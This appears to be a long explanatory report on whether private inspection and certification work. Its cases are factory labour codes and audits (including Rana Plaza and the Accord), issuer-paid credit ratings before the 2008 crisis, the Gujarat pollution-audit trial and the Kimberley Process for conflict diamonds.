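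*Why Corporate Social Responsibility Programs are No Substitute for Workers' Rights*, Anner's summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, describes a case in Honduras, where workers at a factory of the sportswear company Russell Athletic said the company had violated their right to organise. The FLA received two reports on the claim. It accepted the one that dismissed the claim over the one that confirmed it, which was by an expert with ties to the International Labour Organization (ILO). After a campaign by students and activists, more than a hundred universities ended their contracts with Russell.

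Research on other schemes has found a similar pattern. Barrientos and Smith (2006), in *The ETI code of labour practice*, studied suppliers to members of the Ethical Trading Initiative (ETI), a British alliance of companies, unions and campaign groups. According to the ETI, the study covered nearly 30 companies' programmes, with case studies in five countries and three sectors. A banana worker in Costa Rica said that nobody could now work without protective equipment and that sickness had become rare. According to the Australian Institute of Employment Rights' *Labour codes do workers really benefit* (2006), the codes did less for union rights, discrimination and secure employment, and some workers whose hours fell also lost pay. Interviews can show which changes workers noticed, but not how many would have happened without a code.

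In his long fieldwork in Indonesia and China, reviewed in Quack's *Transnational Governance* (2019), Tim Bartley also found better health and safety at suppliers but little progress on collective rights. Chinese factories adopted the required management systems more easily than Indonesian ones, but more of what they did was for show. In Indonesia, where workers had more freedom to protest, negotiations were harder but more likely to change what factories did. The law in China and Vietnam doesn't allow independent unions, so no factory there can fully comply with a code that requires them. By about 2010, those two countries accounted for more than half of FLA members' sourcing, measured by employment.

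### Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza

In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped by barred windows and a locked exit. Weeks earlier, an auditing firm had certified that the factory met SA8000, a labour standard owned by the non-profit Social Accountability International. Auditors look for such hazards and usually find them quite easily, so the audit failed at the kind of task to which audits are best suited.

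The Rana Plaza building, which housed several clothing factories near Dhaka in Bangladesh, collapsed in April 2013 and killed 1,134 people. Auditors had inspected at least two of the factories under a European buyers' code, but the code did not cover whether the building was structurally sound, so even a competent and honest auditor could have passed them.

The collapse also showed why the lack of union rights matters for safety. Cracks had appeared in the building the day before, but managers ordered the workers back inside. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau 2024) reports that many observers linked the disasters of 2012 and 2013 directly to workers' inability to form unions or otherwise hold employers to account. Workers are there every day and could refuse to enter a dangerous building if they had the power.

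### The Accord and the Alliance

After Rana Plaza, Western brands set up two collective programmes in Bangladesh. European buyers signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with trade unions. Several American retailers refused to join because the Accord gave unions a role and subjected brands to binding arbitration. They formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead.

| | Accord | Alliance |
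|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 200 brands, with global and local unions | 29 brands and retailers, mostly North American |
| Factories covered | About 1,600 | 600 to 700 |
| Inspections | Fire, electrical and structural | Fire, electrical and structural |
| Penalty for a factory | Loss of business with every member | Loss of business with every member |
| Unions' remedy against a brand | Binding arbitration | None |
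| After 2018 | New agreements, later extended to Pakistan | Closed; 22 members joined a successor, Nirapon |

Both programmes corrected the main weakness of the earlier audits by sending engineers to examine the buildings. They also made it harder for a factory to ignore one customer and sell to another. The Alliance suspended 179 factories before it closed at the end of 2018. By then, each programme reported that factories had completed about 90% of the repairs it had ordered. These figures are self-reported, but they describe physical work, such as installing fire doors and strengthening columns, which is harder to fake than payroll records.

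Unions could take Accord brands to arbitration, while Alliance members answered only to other companies. In 2016 two global union federations brought cases against two brands, claiming that the brands had not done enough to get their suppliers' factories repaired on time. Both cases ended in settlements, one of them worth $2.3 million, most of it for repairs. Repair rates were similar in the two programmes, which gives no sign that arbitration made factories safer overall. But factories in both programmes were under intense public scrutiny at the time, and a legal claim may matter more when that attention fades.

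In 2020 the Accord's work in Bangladesh passed to the RMG Sustainability Council, which factory owners govern together with brands and unions. Brands and unions signed a successor agreement, the International Accord, in 2021, which kept arbitration. They agreed on a programme for Pakistan at the end of 2022 and renewed the agreement in 2023. Re:Structure Lab's *Cooperation and Punishment in Private Regulation of Labor Standards* nevertheless concludes that no alternative to ordinary audits, including enforceable agreements, has spread on a significant scale.

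The Bangladeshi government oversaw factories outside the Accord and Alliance. By mid-2017, only 210 of these 1,549 factories had formed the safety committees required by law, according to J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. These factories probably also differed from those in the programmes in size and customers, so comparing the two groups is not a good measure of what the programmes achieved.

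### A randomised trial of safety committees

The Alliance planned to enforce the committee law at its own suppliers but could not start everywhere at once. This gave Laura Boudreau, an economist at Columbia University, a rare chance to run an experiment. She chose at random which of 84 factories would go first. In 41 of them, the Alliance trained committee members for two days and then monitored the committee closely for six months. The other 43 waited until the study was over.

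The committees in the first group met and assessed risks more often. Compared with the other factories, theirs scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on an index of compliance with the law and 0.16 higher on an index of safety conditions and awareness. The second gain would move a factory from the middle of the range to ahead of about 56% of the others. In the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by 15 to 16%. Boudreau found no harm to wages, employment or productivity.

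Nearly all the benefit went to factories that were already well managed. In the poorly managed ones, safety did not improve and workers reported lower job satisfaction, at least at first. Some months later, compliance with the committee law was still higher, but the difference in the safety index was no longer statistically significant.

This trial provides some of the best evidence that buyers can make suppliers obey a law that the state does not enforce, but it tested only a small part of the regime. Every factory in the trial already had a committee, at least on paper, and the factories in the waiting group were still subject to the Alliance's building inspections and threat of suspension. The trial was too small and too short to measure an effect on deaths.

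### Threats and production methods

Amengual and Distelhorst studied the threat of lost orders, using Gap's records on 1,366 factories in 33 countries from 2010 to 2019. They compared factories that scored just below the audit's pass mark with those just above it, a method known as regression discontinuity. Comparing all failing factories with all passing ones would be misleading, because the failing factories were worse to begin with. Factories that fail by one point are much like those that pass by one point, so a difference in their next scores is probably the result of the failing grade.

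Until mid-2016, a factory that failed its audit got closer monitoring and help with corrections. From then on, Gap's purchasing managers also told the factory that it could lose its orders, and they usually gave it one more chance. The table shows the estimated effect of failing on the factory's next audit score.

| Period | Consequence of failing | Effect on next score | 95% confidence interval |
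|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | Help | −1.2 points | −4.0 to 1.6 |
| 2015 to mid-2016 | Help | −2.2 points | −19.6 to 15.1 |
| Mid-2016 to 2019 | Help and a threat | +11.6 points | 2.8 to 20.4 |

With the threat in place, failing made a factory 22 percentage points more likely to pass its next audit. We can conclude very little from the middle row, because its interval includes the whole effect of the later threats. The case that help alone failed therefore depends on the first period, when Gap used a different scoring system, though that estimate is precise enough to rule out all but a very small benefit. The published version, *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2025), adds that suppliers responded most when they faced many competitors or had a long relationship with Gap. These are the suppliers we would expect to lose most if Gap left.

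A stronger threat also gives managers a stronger reason to cheat. Amengual and Distelhorst partly address this problem by finding the same effect in audits that Gap does not control, which are run by Better Work, a programme of the ILO and the World Bank's private lending arm. But those auditors also depend on payroll records and interviews, so some of the improvement could be better concealment. The estimate applies only to factories near the pass mark, and a factory far below it might give up trying to reach it.

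Nike improved labour standards at some of its clothing suppliers by helping them change how they made clothes. From 2008 it encouraged suppliers to adopt lean manufacturing, a system derived from Toyota's, in which factories hold less unfinished stock and workers help with quality control and problem solving. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke, 2017) used difference-in-differences to estimate the effects in more than 300 factories in 11 countries from 2009 to 2013. Adopting lean reduced the share of failing labour grades, which mostly reflected pay and working hours, by 15 percentage points. It had no clear effect on health and safety, and none on labour grades in China.

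The results of Nike's programme were almost the reverse of the usual pattern, in which safety improves but pay and hours do not. Distelhorst and colleagues suggest that factories treat workers better when they have trained them and would find them costly to replace. Factories chose whether to adopt the system, so selection could explain part of the result, although the result held up when the researchers checked earlier trends. The programme was also much more demanding than an audit. Nike set up a training centre and needed factory owners to commit for several years.

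### Do low prices defeat the codes?

Suppliers and unions often object that brands demand better conditions while paying prices that make them impossible. Anner (2018) calls this a "sourcing squeeze", in which buyers cut both the price and the time they allow for an order, making it harder for factory committees to deal with overtime or anything costly. A South African fruit supplier told Barrientos and Smith that pressure on prices kept wages from rising. Nike concluded that its own purchasing practices had contributed to overtime violations at its suppliers. A late change to an order can force a factory either to miss the deadline or to break the code, and the purchasing department will notice only a missed deadline.

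Better labour standards do not necessarily bring a factory more business. *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation* (Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin 2019) matched audit results with purchase orders at a retailer with a good reputation on labour issues. The retailer dropped factories with very poor records, but factories that improved did not get more orders. If anything, orders tended to increase at factories whose standards got worse. Suppliers therefore had a reason to keep standards high enough to avoid being dropped, but little reason to improve them further.

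The objection is less convincing for cheap improvements. Gap's suppliers raised their scores when Gap threatened them, even though it didn't promise higher prices. The Bangladeshi committees improved safety with no measurable loss of productivity. Clearing a blocked exit costs very little, so low prices are a poor excuse for not doing it. Higher wages and shorter hours cost more, and a supplier may lose orders if it pays for them and its competitors don't.

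Indonesia in the 1990s is the best-studied case in which activism raised wages. Harrison and Scorse's *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism* (2010) compared wage growth before and after the campaigns against Nike, Adidas and Reebok began. It found large real wage increases at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the targeted industries and regions, relative to wage growth elsewhere. An earlier draft, *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004), estimated that the campaigns and a higher minimum wage together raised real wages for unskilled workers at targeted plants by 50%.

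Little of this can be attributed to factory audits. According to Boudreau, the campaigns led the Indonesian government to raise the minimum wage. Because the minimum wage also applies to a supplier's local competitors, it reduces the competitive disadvantage of paying more, though it does not protect the supplier from competitors abroad. Harrison and Scorse found that investment and profits fell and that smaller plants became more likely to close, although in the draft, employment gains at surviving plants offset the jobs lost at targeted plants that closed.

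## What do credit rating agencies show about inspectors paid by those they judge?

The company selling a bond usually pays for its credit rating, an arrangement economists call the issuer-pays model. Forest managers likewise pay the firms that certify them, and factory auditors often depend on the industry they inspect. Ratings are useful for studying this conflict of interest because researchers can compare thousands of them with what borrowers later repaid. The evidence suggests that issuer payment pushes ratings up, especially when the fee is large or the borrower is weak. In an experiment in India, pollution auditors reported more honestly and plants polluted less once someone other than the plant chose and paid the auditors and rechecked their work.

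### What a rating is and who pays for it

A credit rating is a letter grade that predicts how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors call grades from AAA, the best, down to BBB− "investment grade" and anything lower "junk". Three American firms, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issue about 98% of all ratings, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the 2011 report of a two-year inquiry by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

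Before the crash of 1929, investors paid for ratings by subscription. The agencies did badly at predicting the fall in bond prices that followed, and their business stagnated for decades. In 1970 they began to charge issuers instead. An article on the economics site VoxEU attributes the change partly to photocopiers, which let investors copy the rating manuals without paying.

One advantage of having issuers pay is that anyone can see the rating for free. Charging investors instead would also create a conflict of interest, because a fund that already owns a bond does not want an agency to downgrade it.

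The American rules that tied banks' bond holdings to ratings also limited how many junk bonds insurers and pension funds could hold, and sometimes required banks to set aside extra capital against such bonds. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, decided whose ratings counted for its own rules. Until 2006, when Congress defined what a recognised agency was, the SEC had recognised only three. An issuer therefore needed a good grade from one of a few firms to reach many buyers, even if those buyers doubted its accuracy. The agencies had little to fear from investors' lawsuits, which courts dismissed after the agencies argued that ratings were opinions protected as free speech.

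### How risky mortgages became AAA securities

An investment bank would buy thousands of home loans, pool them and sell claims on the repayments in slices called tranches. The lowest tranche took the first losses, and the top tranche lost money only after the ones below it had lost everything. A rating agency used a model to estimate how large the lower tranches had to be for the top one to be rated AAA. If the estimate was 30% of the pool, the other 70% could be rated AAA. If the bank persuaded the agency to accept 20%, it would raise the AAA share to 80%, and AAA securities were the easiest to sell.

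Banks then pooled the riskier tranches of many mortgage securities into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and divided those into tranches too. The agencies' CDO models used the pooled tranches' existing ratings and assumptions about how likely those tranches were to fail together. The agencies did not re-examine the underlying mortgages for these models.

An invented example shows how much that second assumption matters. Suppose a CDO holds ten tranches, each with a 10% chance of failing, and its AAA slice loses money only if at least four fail. The chance of a loss is about 1.3% if the failures are independent, but 10% if the ten always fail or survive together. A nationwide fall in house prices makes the tranches much more likely to fail together.

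The agencies' mortgage models had too little data on newer kinds of loans, such as interest-only mortgages. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also found that the agencies knew about mortgage fraud, lax lending and unsustainable house prices but did not adequately include them in their models. By 2006 Moody's and S&P had better models, but they failed to use them to re-evaluate the securities they had already rated.

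Banks also negotiated the details of their proposed deals with an agency and could take their business elsewhere if they didn't like the answer. In 2004, S&P managers discussed changing their criteria for some CDOs because of the "ongoing threat of losing deals". At Moody's, Richard Michalek, a senior analyst, testified that investment banks had complained about his many comments on deal documents, and that the head of his group then asked him why he should keep his job.

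A rating agency that lost a deal lost a large fee. The press release *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011) puts the fees at up to $135,000 for rating a mortgage security and $750,000 for a CDO. The chairman of a separate federal inquiry, quoted in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*, calculated that Moody's revenue from rating complex products grew by 523% between 1998 and 2007.

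Yet Moody's rated about 96% of the CDO market in 2003, so banks rarely carried out the threat to leave. The threat may have been weak, or Moody's may usually have given the banks what they wanted.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, provide more direct evidence of favourable treatment. They studied 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often allowed a larger AAA slice than its own main model supported. Deals that did worst in the model got the largest upward adjustments. The CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. An adjustment can be legitimate if an analyst knows something the model leaves out, but deals adjusted for that reason should have held up well.

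*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites an earlier paper by Griffin and Tang that compared two teams within one agency. The team that monitored existing CDOs judged them more accurately than the team that sold new ratings, and the size of the difference predicted later downgrades. Because both teams worked for the same agency, a general lack of skill there is a less convincing explanation for the less accurate ratings.

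### The downgrades of 2007 and what they prove

Late payments on risky mortgages rose sharply in late 2006, but Moody's and S&P kept issuing AAA ratings for another six months. In the first week of July 2007, S&P rated more than 1,500 new mortgage securities. On 10 July, Moody's downgraded 399 securities backed by subprime loans, and two days later S&P downgraded 498. Investors whose rules required investment-grade holdings had to sell, and the market for these securities froze and then collapsed. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded, or warned that it might downgrade, more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs).

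The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the share of mortgage securities originally rated AAA that had fallen to junk by February 2010. Alt-A loans required little or no proof of income, and subprime loans went to borrowers with poor credit.

| Year issued | Prime, fixed rate | Alt-A, fixed rate | Subprime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 3% | 10% | 11% |
| 2005 | 39% | 73% | 53% |
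| 2006 | 81% | 96% | 93% |
| 2007 | 92% | 98% | 91% |

These figures show how badly the ratings failed as forecasts, but they overstate investors' eventual losses. Ospina and Uhlig found in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018) that AAA mortgage securities had lost only 2.3% on average by 2013. But some AAA tranches of CDOs became worthless.

The table also partly supports the agencies' defence. HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis* quotes a statement from S&P that, like many others, it had not foreseen the speed and extent of the housing downturn. Even securities backed by prime loans failed in large numbers, so a shared mistake about house prices must explain much of the disaster. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the other federal inquiry, also blamed major firms and investors for relying blindly on ratings.

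Emails about market share show that analysts worked under pressure, but investigators chose those emails from hundreds of thousands of documents. One S&P executive wrote in July 2007 that he had never seen a more ethical organisation and that its real weakness was arrogance. The emails don't show whether agencies paid by investors would have made the same mistakes. To find out, researchers need cases in which the source of payment differed.

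### Does the source of payment change the rating?

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings before and after S&P began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had charged them since 1970, but S&P did not until 1974. Between those dates, Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds. After S&P made the change, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds likely to bring larger fees or issued by weaker borrowers, where it had most to gain from being generous.

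Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a change in the economy cannot easily explain the result. S&P might have been too strict before 1974 and then corrected itself, but that would not explain why the increase depended on the fee.

Higher ratings can still be accurate, so in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) also tested accuracy when they studied the growth of Fitch, a third issuer-paid agency. As Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. Their ratings also matched bond yields less closely, and yields reflect how risky investors think a bond is. This evidence is weaker than the 1974 comparison because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were becoming harder to rate for other reasons. Still, it suggests that more competition may not solve the problem, since an issuer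 with more agencies to choose from can more easily find a generous one.

A competitor paid by investors seems to have the opposite effect. Xia (2014), in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, compared S&P's ratings of companies before and after Egan-Jones, a small investor-paid agency, began to cover them. After coverage began, S&P's ratings responded more to changes in credit risk, and its rating changes gave investors more new information. But Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and it may have picked companies that investors were starting to worry about, which S&P would have watched more closely anyway. If Egan-Jones's coverage did cause the improvement, a second rating from an independent agency can make issuer-paid ratings better without replacing them.

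### The argument from reputation

Defenders of having issuers pay for ratings reply that if an agency became known for selling good grades, its ratings would soon lose their value. The VoxEU article notes that twentieth-century studies found ratings reasonably good at predicting defaults on corporate bonds. The ratings were better at ranking borrowers by risk than at showing the absolute risk, because the default rate for a given grade changed over time.

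Reputation is more likely to keep ratings honest for ordinary corporate bonds than for mortgage securities. Many companies have issued bonds for decades, outsiders can read their accounts, and no single company provides much of an agency's income. Mortgage securities were newer and harder for outsiders to assess, and a few investment banks brought the agencies many of the deals. The ratings on these securities also failed all at once, after the agencies had collected years of fees. Shares in Moody's and in S&P's parent company fell by nearly 70% between January 2007 and January 2009, although the stock market also fell heavily.

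But the studies of the 1974 change and of Fitch's growth are both about corporate bonds. Reputation therefore seems to reduce the bias for simple, frequently rated products but not remove it.

### What the reforms changed

The first reform came in 2008, before the inquiries had finished, when the attorney general of New York reached an agreement with the agencies that required issuers to pay upfront. An agency would then earn something even if the issuer disliked its preliminary view, but the issuer still chose which agency to approach.

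In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis. The Act told federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules, created an SEC office to examine the rating agencies every year, and required more disclosure. These measures reduced the demand for high ratings that federal rules had created and made the rating agencies easier to supervise.

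The reforms did little to change who pays the agencies, as Insurance Journal (2011) reported. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign agencies to new structured products, which would have stopped issuers from shopping for the first rating, but the final law only ordered a study. The subcommittee later urged the SEC to rank agencies by accuracy. Neither the board nor an official ranking was created, and the largest agencies still get most of their rating income from issuers.

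S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle prosecutors' claims over its pre-crisis ratings, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay about $864 million. The Moody's settlement also included compliance commitments, parts of which appear in Equipo Nizkor's *Statement of Facts* (2017). Penalties this large may deter an agency, but they came about a decade after the ratings.

### The Gujarat experiment

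No government has run a randomized trial of a different way to pay for credit ratings. The closest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the pollution regulator. Since 1996, a court order had required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution.

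The system had strict safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a licence, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose the licence for false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants. Researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system and left the others under the old one.

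| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the results | The regulator, with little scrutiny | Engineering colleges, which re-measured a random 20% of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |

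Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants still under the old system. For airborne dust, auditors there reported only 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors reported 73% of readings just below the limit, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

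The new system reduced this false reporting by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported violations more often at the plants they audited under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

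Honest reports hardly raised the share of readings within the legal limit, because the reductions in pollution came almost entirely from the worst polluters. Those plants also had the most reason to fear punishment. The regulator closed plants, threatened to close them or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit.

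The researchers tested the changes together, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not introduce it at random. Higher fees alone would probably have achieved little, since an auditor could have kept the extra money and still invented readings. Assigning auditors at random without second measurements would have left them free to take bribes.

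Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the effects might shrink over time if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the researchers promoted their findings within Indian government agencies and at the US Environmental Protection Agency. Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors at random in 2015.

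The results apply most easily to inspections of things that a second inspector can measure soon afterwards. In Gujarat, the typical second measurement came ten days after the audit. Nobody can check a credit rating that quickly, because a default may take years. A ratings board could still assign agencies and pay them from a common fund, but it would have to wait much longer to reward accuracy. Gujarat's regulator could also shut down a plant, which a voluntary scheme cannot do.

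### Who inspects, and how often

Clients in other industries also favour lenient inspectors. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, review research on several kinds of audit and report that car owners tend to choose lenient emissions testers and to leave stations that fail their cars. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient if they hope to sell the client something else. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, and failed to stop it from overstating its profits. One study Raji and colleagues cite found that financial audits were of lower quality when clients were willing to buy other services from the auditor in future.

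Who pays an inspector is only one influence on what the inspector reports. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 supplier audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, not the buyer, paid for the audit, which agrees with the evidence from credit ratings. Auditors also reported fewer violations when a member of the team had audited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when all its members were men.

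These are correlations, since nobody assigned the auditors at random. A returning auditor might find fewer violations because the factory has fixed them. That would not explain the differences linked to auditors' training and gender, though audit firms may send different teams to different kinds of factory. If the auditors cause these differences, two identical factories could get different results depending on who visited, even if both auditors were honest.

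Changing auditors regularly would prevent them from becoming too familiar with a factory, but each new auditor has to learn how it works. Raji and colleagues describe mixed evidence on this trade-off. In one study of American financial audits, changing the lead partner had few benefits overall, although companies corrected more of their past accounts in the two years after a change. In food safety, frequent contact may make inspectors more expert but also easier to pressure or bribe.

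## Did the Kimberley Process curb the trade in conflict diamonds?

The Kimberley Process certifies that rough diamonds have not funded rebel armies. Governments certify their own exports and review one another, a conflict of interest similar to that of rating agencies, which take fees from the companies they judge. The trade in conflict diamonds shrank around the time the scheme began in 2003, but the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone had already ended. One careful study links the scheme to less fighting in diamond areas, although the size of the effect is uncertain. The scheme doesn't cover violence by governments, and any participant can block a change to that rule.

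### The problem and the scheme

In the 1990s, rebels in several African countries paid for their wars by selling diamonds. *The Truth About Diamonds* (2006), by Global Witness, one of the groups that had campaigned against the trade, states that the rebel group UNITA controlled 60 to 70% of Angola's production. In Sierra Leone, the Revolutionary United Front mined up to $125 million worth a year. Many of these diamonds were alluvial, meaning rivers had carried them far from the rock where they formed, so people could dig them up with simple tools.

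The UN Security Council banned diamonds from Angola in 1998, and from Sierra Leone in 2000, unless they carried a government certificate. Rebels got around the bans by smuggling stones through neighbouring countries that required no certificate. Companies and producing countries feared that shoppers who could not tell conflict diamonds from others would stop buying diamonds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Diamonds and Conflict*. Governments, companies and campaigners began talks in Kimberley, South Africa, in May 2000, and launched the Kimberley Process certification scheme in January 2003.

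*Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), the version annexed to EU law, requires a certificate for every shipment of rough diamonds that leaves a participating country. Participants may trade rough diamonds only with one another, so a country that stays out loses most of its legal market. The scheme is not a treaty, and each government has to put the rules into its own law. Participants review one another's controls and make decisions by consensus.

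Diamond companies run a separate scheme, the System of Warranties, in which sellers declare on their invoices that their diamonds are conflict-free. It also covers polished stones, which the government certificates do not. Amnesty International's *Diamond industry fails to clean up its act* describes it as the industry's main form of self-regulation and reports that the World Diamond Council, the trade body behind it, approved reforms in 2018. But the Kimberley Process doesn't require companies to undergo independent audits or publish the results, as the research group IPIS and several campaign groups point out in *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer to today’s mineral governance*. The private part of the regime therefore depends largely on sellers' own declarations.

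### Where the success figures come from

The Kimberley Process credits its certificates with reducing conflict diamonds from 15% of the market in the 1990s to 1% today, according to IDEX Online's *Sunk* (2025), but the evidence for both figures is weak.

The 15% figure is a campaigners' estimate. Global Witness starts from UN reports that UNITA exported an average of $700 million a year in 1996 and 1997, which it puts at 10% of world trade, implying a total trade of $7 billion. Adding the Sierra Leone rebels' highest annual output raises the share to only about 12%, so the rest must come from other conflicts or from guesswork. ODI's *The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme for Rough Diamonds* also gives "as much as 15%", but of annual production worth $10 billion. The two rebel groups' share of that amount would be about 8%.

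The industry's estimate was always lower than the campaigners'. A 2001 press article archived by the Global Policy Forum quotes the mining company De Beers as putting the share at 4%. The encyclopedia article *Blood diamond* attributes estimates of 4% for 1999 and about 1% for 2004 to the World Diamond Council. The usual success claim thus compares the campaigners' high starting figure with the industry's low final one. On the industry's figures alone, the share fell by about three quarters instead of by more than nine tenths.

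A bigger problem for the claim is that two of the wars funded by diamonds ended before the scheme took effect in 2003. Sierra Leone's ended in January 2002, and Angola's ended that April, weeks after government troops killed UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi. Global Witness attributed the fall in conflict diamonds to peace agreements and warned that the scheme was still not strong enough to stop the trade.

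The worldwide share of conflict diamonds could be very low even while the Kimberley Process's controls were failing in a country where rebels still held diamond fields, such as Côte d'Ivoire. In 2006 Global Witness cited a UN finding that up to $23 million of diamonds from the rebel-held part of the country were reaching the legal trade through Mali and Ghana, and that Ghana was certifying them as conflict-free. That is only about 0.2% of a $10 billion market.

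### Did the scheme reduce fighting?

The scheme might still have made it harder for rebels to pay for a war. Binzel, Fehr and Link (2024), in *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?*, tested this by dividing Africa into 10,128 squares about 55 kilometres across. The geology and river courses suggested alluvial diamonds in 689 of them. The researchers used geology instead of the location of actual mines because fighting affects where people dig.

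They then used difference-in-differences to compare how often battles occurred in diamond squares and other squares from 1997 to 2013. They counted 2002 as the first year of the scheme because negotiators had asked countries to start issuing certificates before the official launch.

In an average year between 1997 and 2000, 8.6% of diamond squares had at least one battle. This fell to 3.8% in 2002–2005, while the share in other squares fell only from 3.6% to 3.1%. The relative fall is therefore (8.6 − 3.8) − (3.6 − 3.1) = 4.3 percentage points. Binzel and colleagues' main estimate is higher, at 5.5 points, because they compare each period with 2001 alone. In the table below, the comparisons with 1997–2000 come from subtracting one of their published estimates from another. The first of these is 4.4 rather than 4.3 because of rounding.

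| Relative fall in battles (percentage points) | All Africa, from 2001 | All Africa, from 1997–2000 | Without Angola and Sierra Leone, from 2001 | Without Angola and Sierra Leone, from 1997–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2005 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 2006–2009 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 2010–2013 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 2.7 |

The choice of starting year matters most when Angola and Sierra Leone are left out. Battles in the remaining diamond areas fell by 2.8 points in the scheme's first years compared with 2001, but by only 1 point compared with the four years before that. Those areas had an unusually violent 2001, so some of the decline may have been a return to normal.

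The estimates grow over time partly because fighting increased elsewhere. In 2010–2013, 5.1% of the other squares had a battle in an average year, compared with 4.1% of the diamond squares, which was slightly above their level in 2002–2005. We can credit the scheme with the whole difference only if we assume that fighting would otherwise have increased as much in diamond areas as it did elsewhere.

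Two further tests support the study's conclusion. The relative fall from 2001 to 2002–2005 was still 4.5 points after controlling for each country's own year-to-year changes. Areas suited to small-scale gold mining, which the scheme does not cover, showed no similar decline, so a general calming of mining areas is unlikely to explain the fall.

Neither test fully removes the effect of peace agreements. If an army had been fighting mainly over diamond fields, a ceasefire would reduce battles most in those fields, even without certificates. The study's test that excludes Angola and Sierra Leone still includes Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where wars also ended in 2003. The UN's diamond sanctions may also have contributed to the decline in fighting.

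Binzel and colleagues mention only two earlier estimates. Heffernan compared whole countries using synthetic controls and found that the scheme reduced conflict. Berman and colleagues found no substantial effect, but they concentrated on industrial mines. The evidence makes some reduction in fighting plausible, but it is too limited to show that certificates ended the conflict diamond trade.

### Better records and government revenue

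Defenders of the scheme also argue, more convincingly, that it brought more of the diamond trade into the open, where governments could record and tax it. Before 2003, producing countries' export figures often differed greatly from their customers' import figures. Participants now have to report their production and trade, and Binzel and colleagues state that the scheme led to a significant increase in producing countries' official exports.

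Sierra Leone's official exports passed $140 million in 2005, slightly more than the rebels had mined in their best years. A government can tax official exports, which gives it more money and may leave its opponents with less. But the end of the war would have increased these exports even without the Kimberley Process. Global Witness found that little of the money reached ordinary people. Kono district still had no electricity after more than 70 years of diamond mining.

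Research described in *Price Responses of Rwandan Tungsten Exports under Conflict Minerals Regulation* (2026) suggests that certification may increase trade by giving buyers better information but make exports less competitive by adding compliance costs. This research includes a study by Borsky and Leiter of the Kimberley Process's effect on the diamond trade between 1996 and 2015.

### The embargo on the Central African Republic

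In 2013 a rebel coalition seized power in the Central African Republic, and the Kimberley Process banned the country's diamond exports. Governments had designed the scheme for this kind of case. According to IPIS and its co-authors, the scheme has officially classed only two situations as involving conflict diamonds, this one and the one in Côte d'Ivoire.

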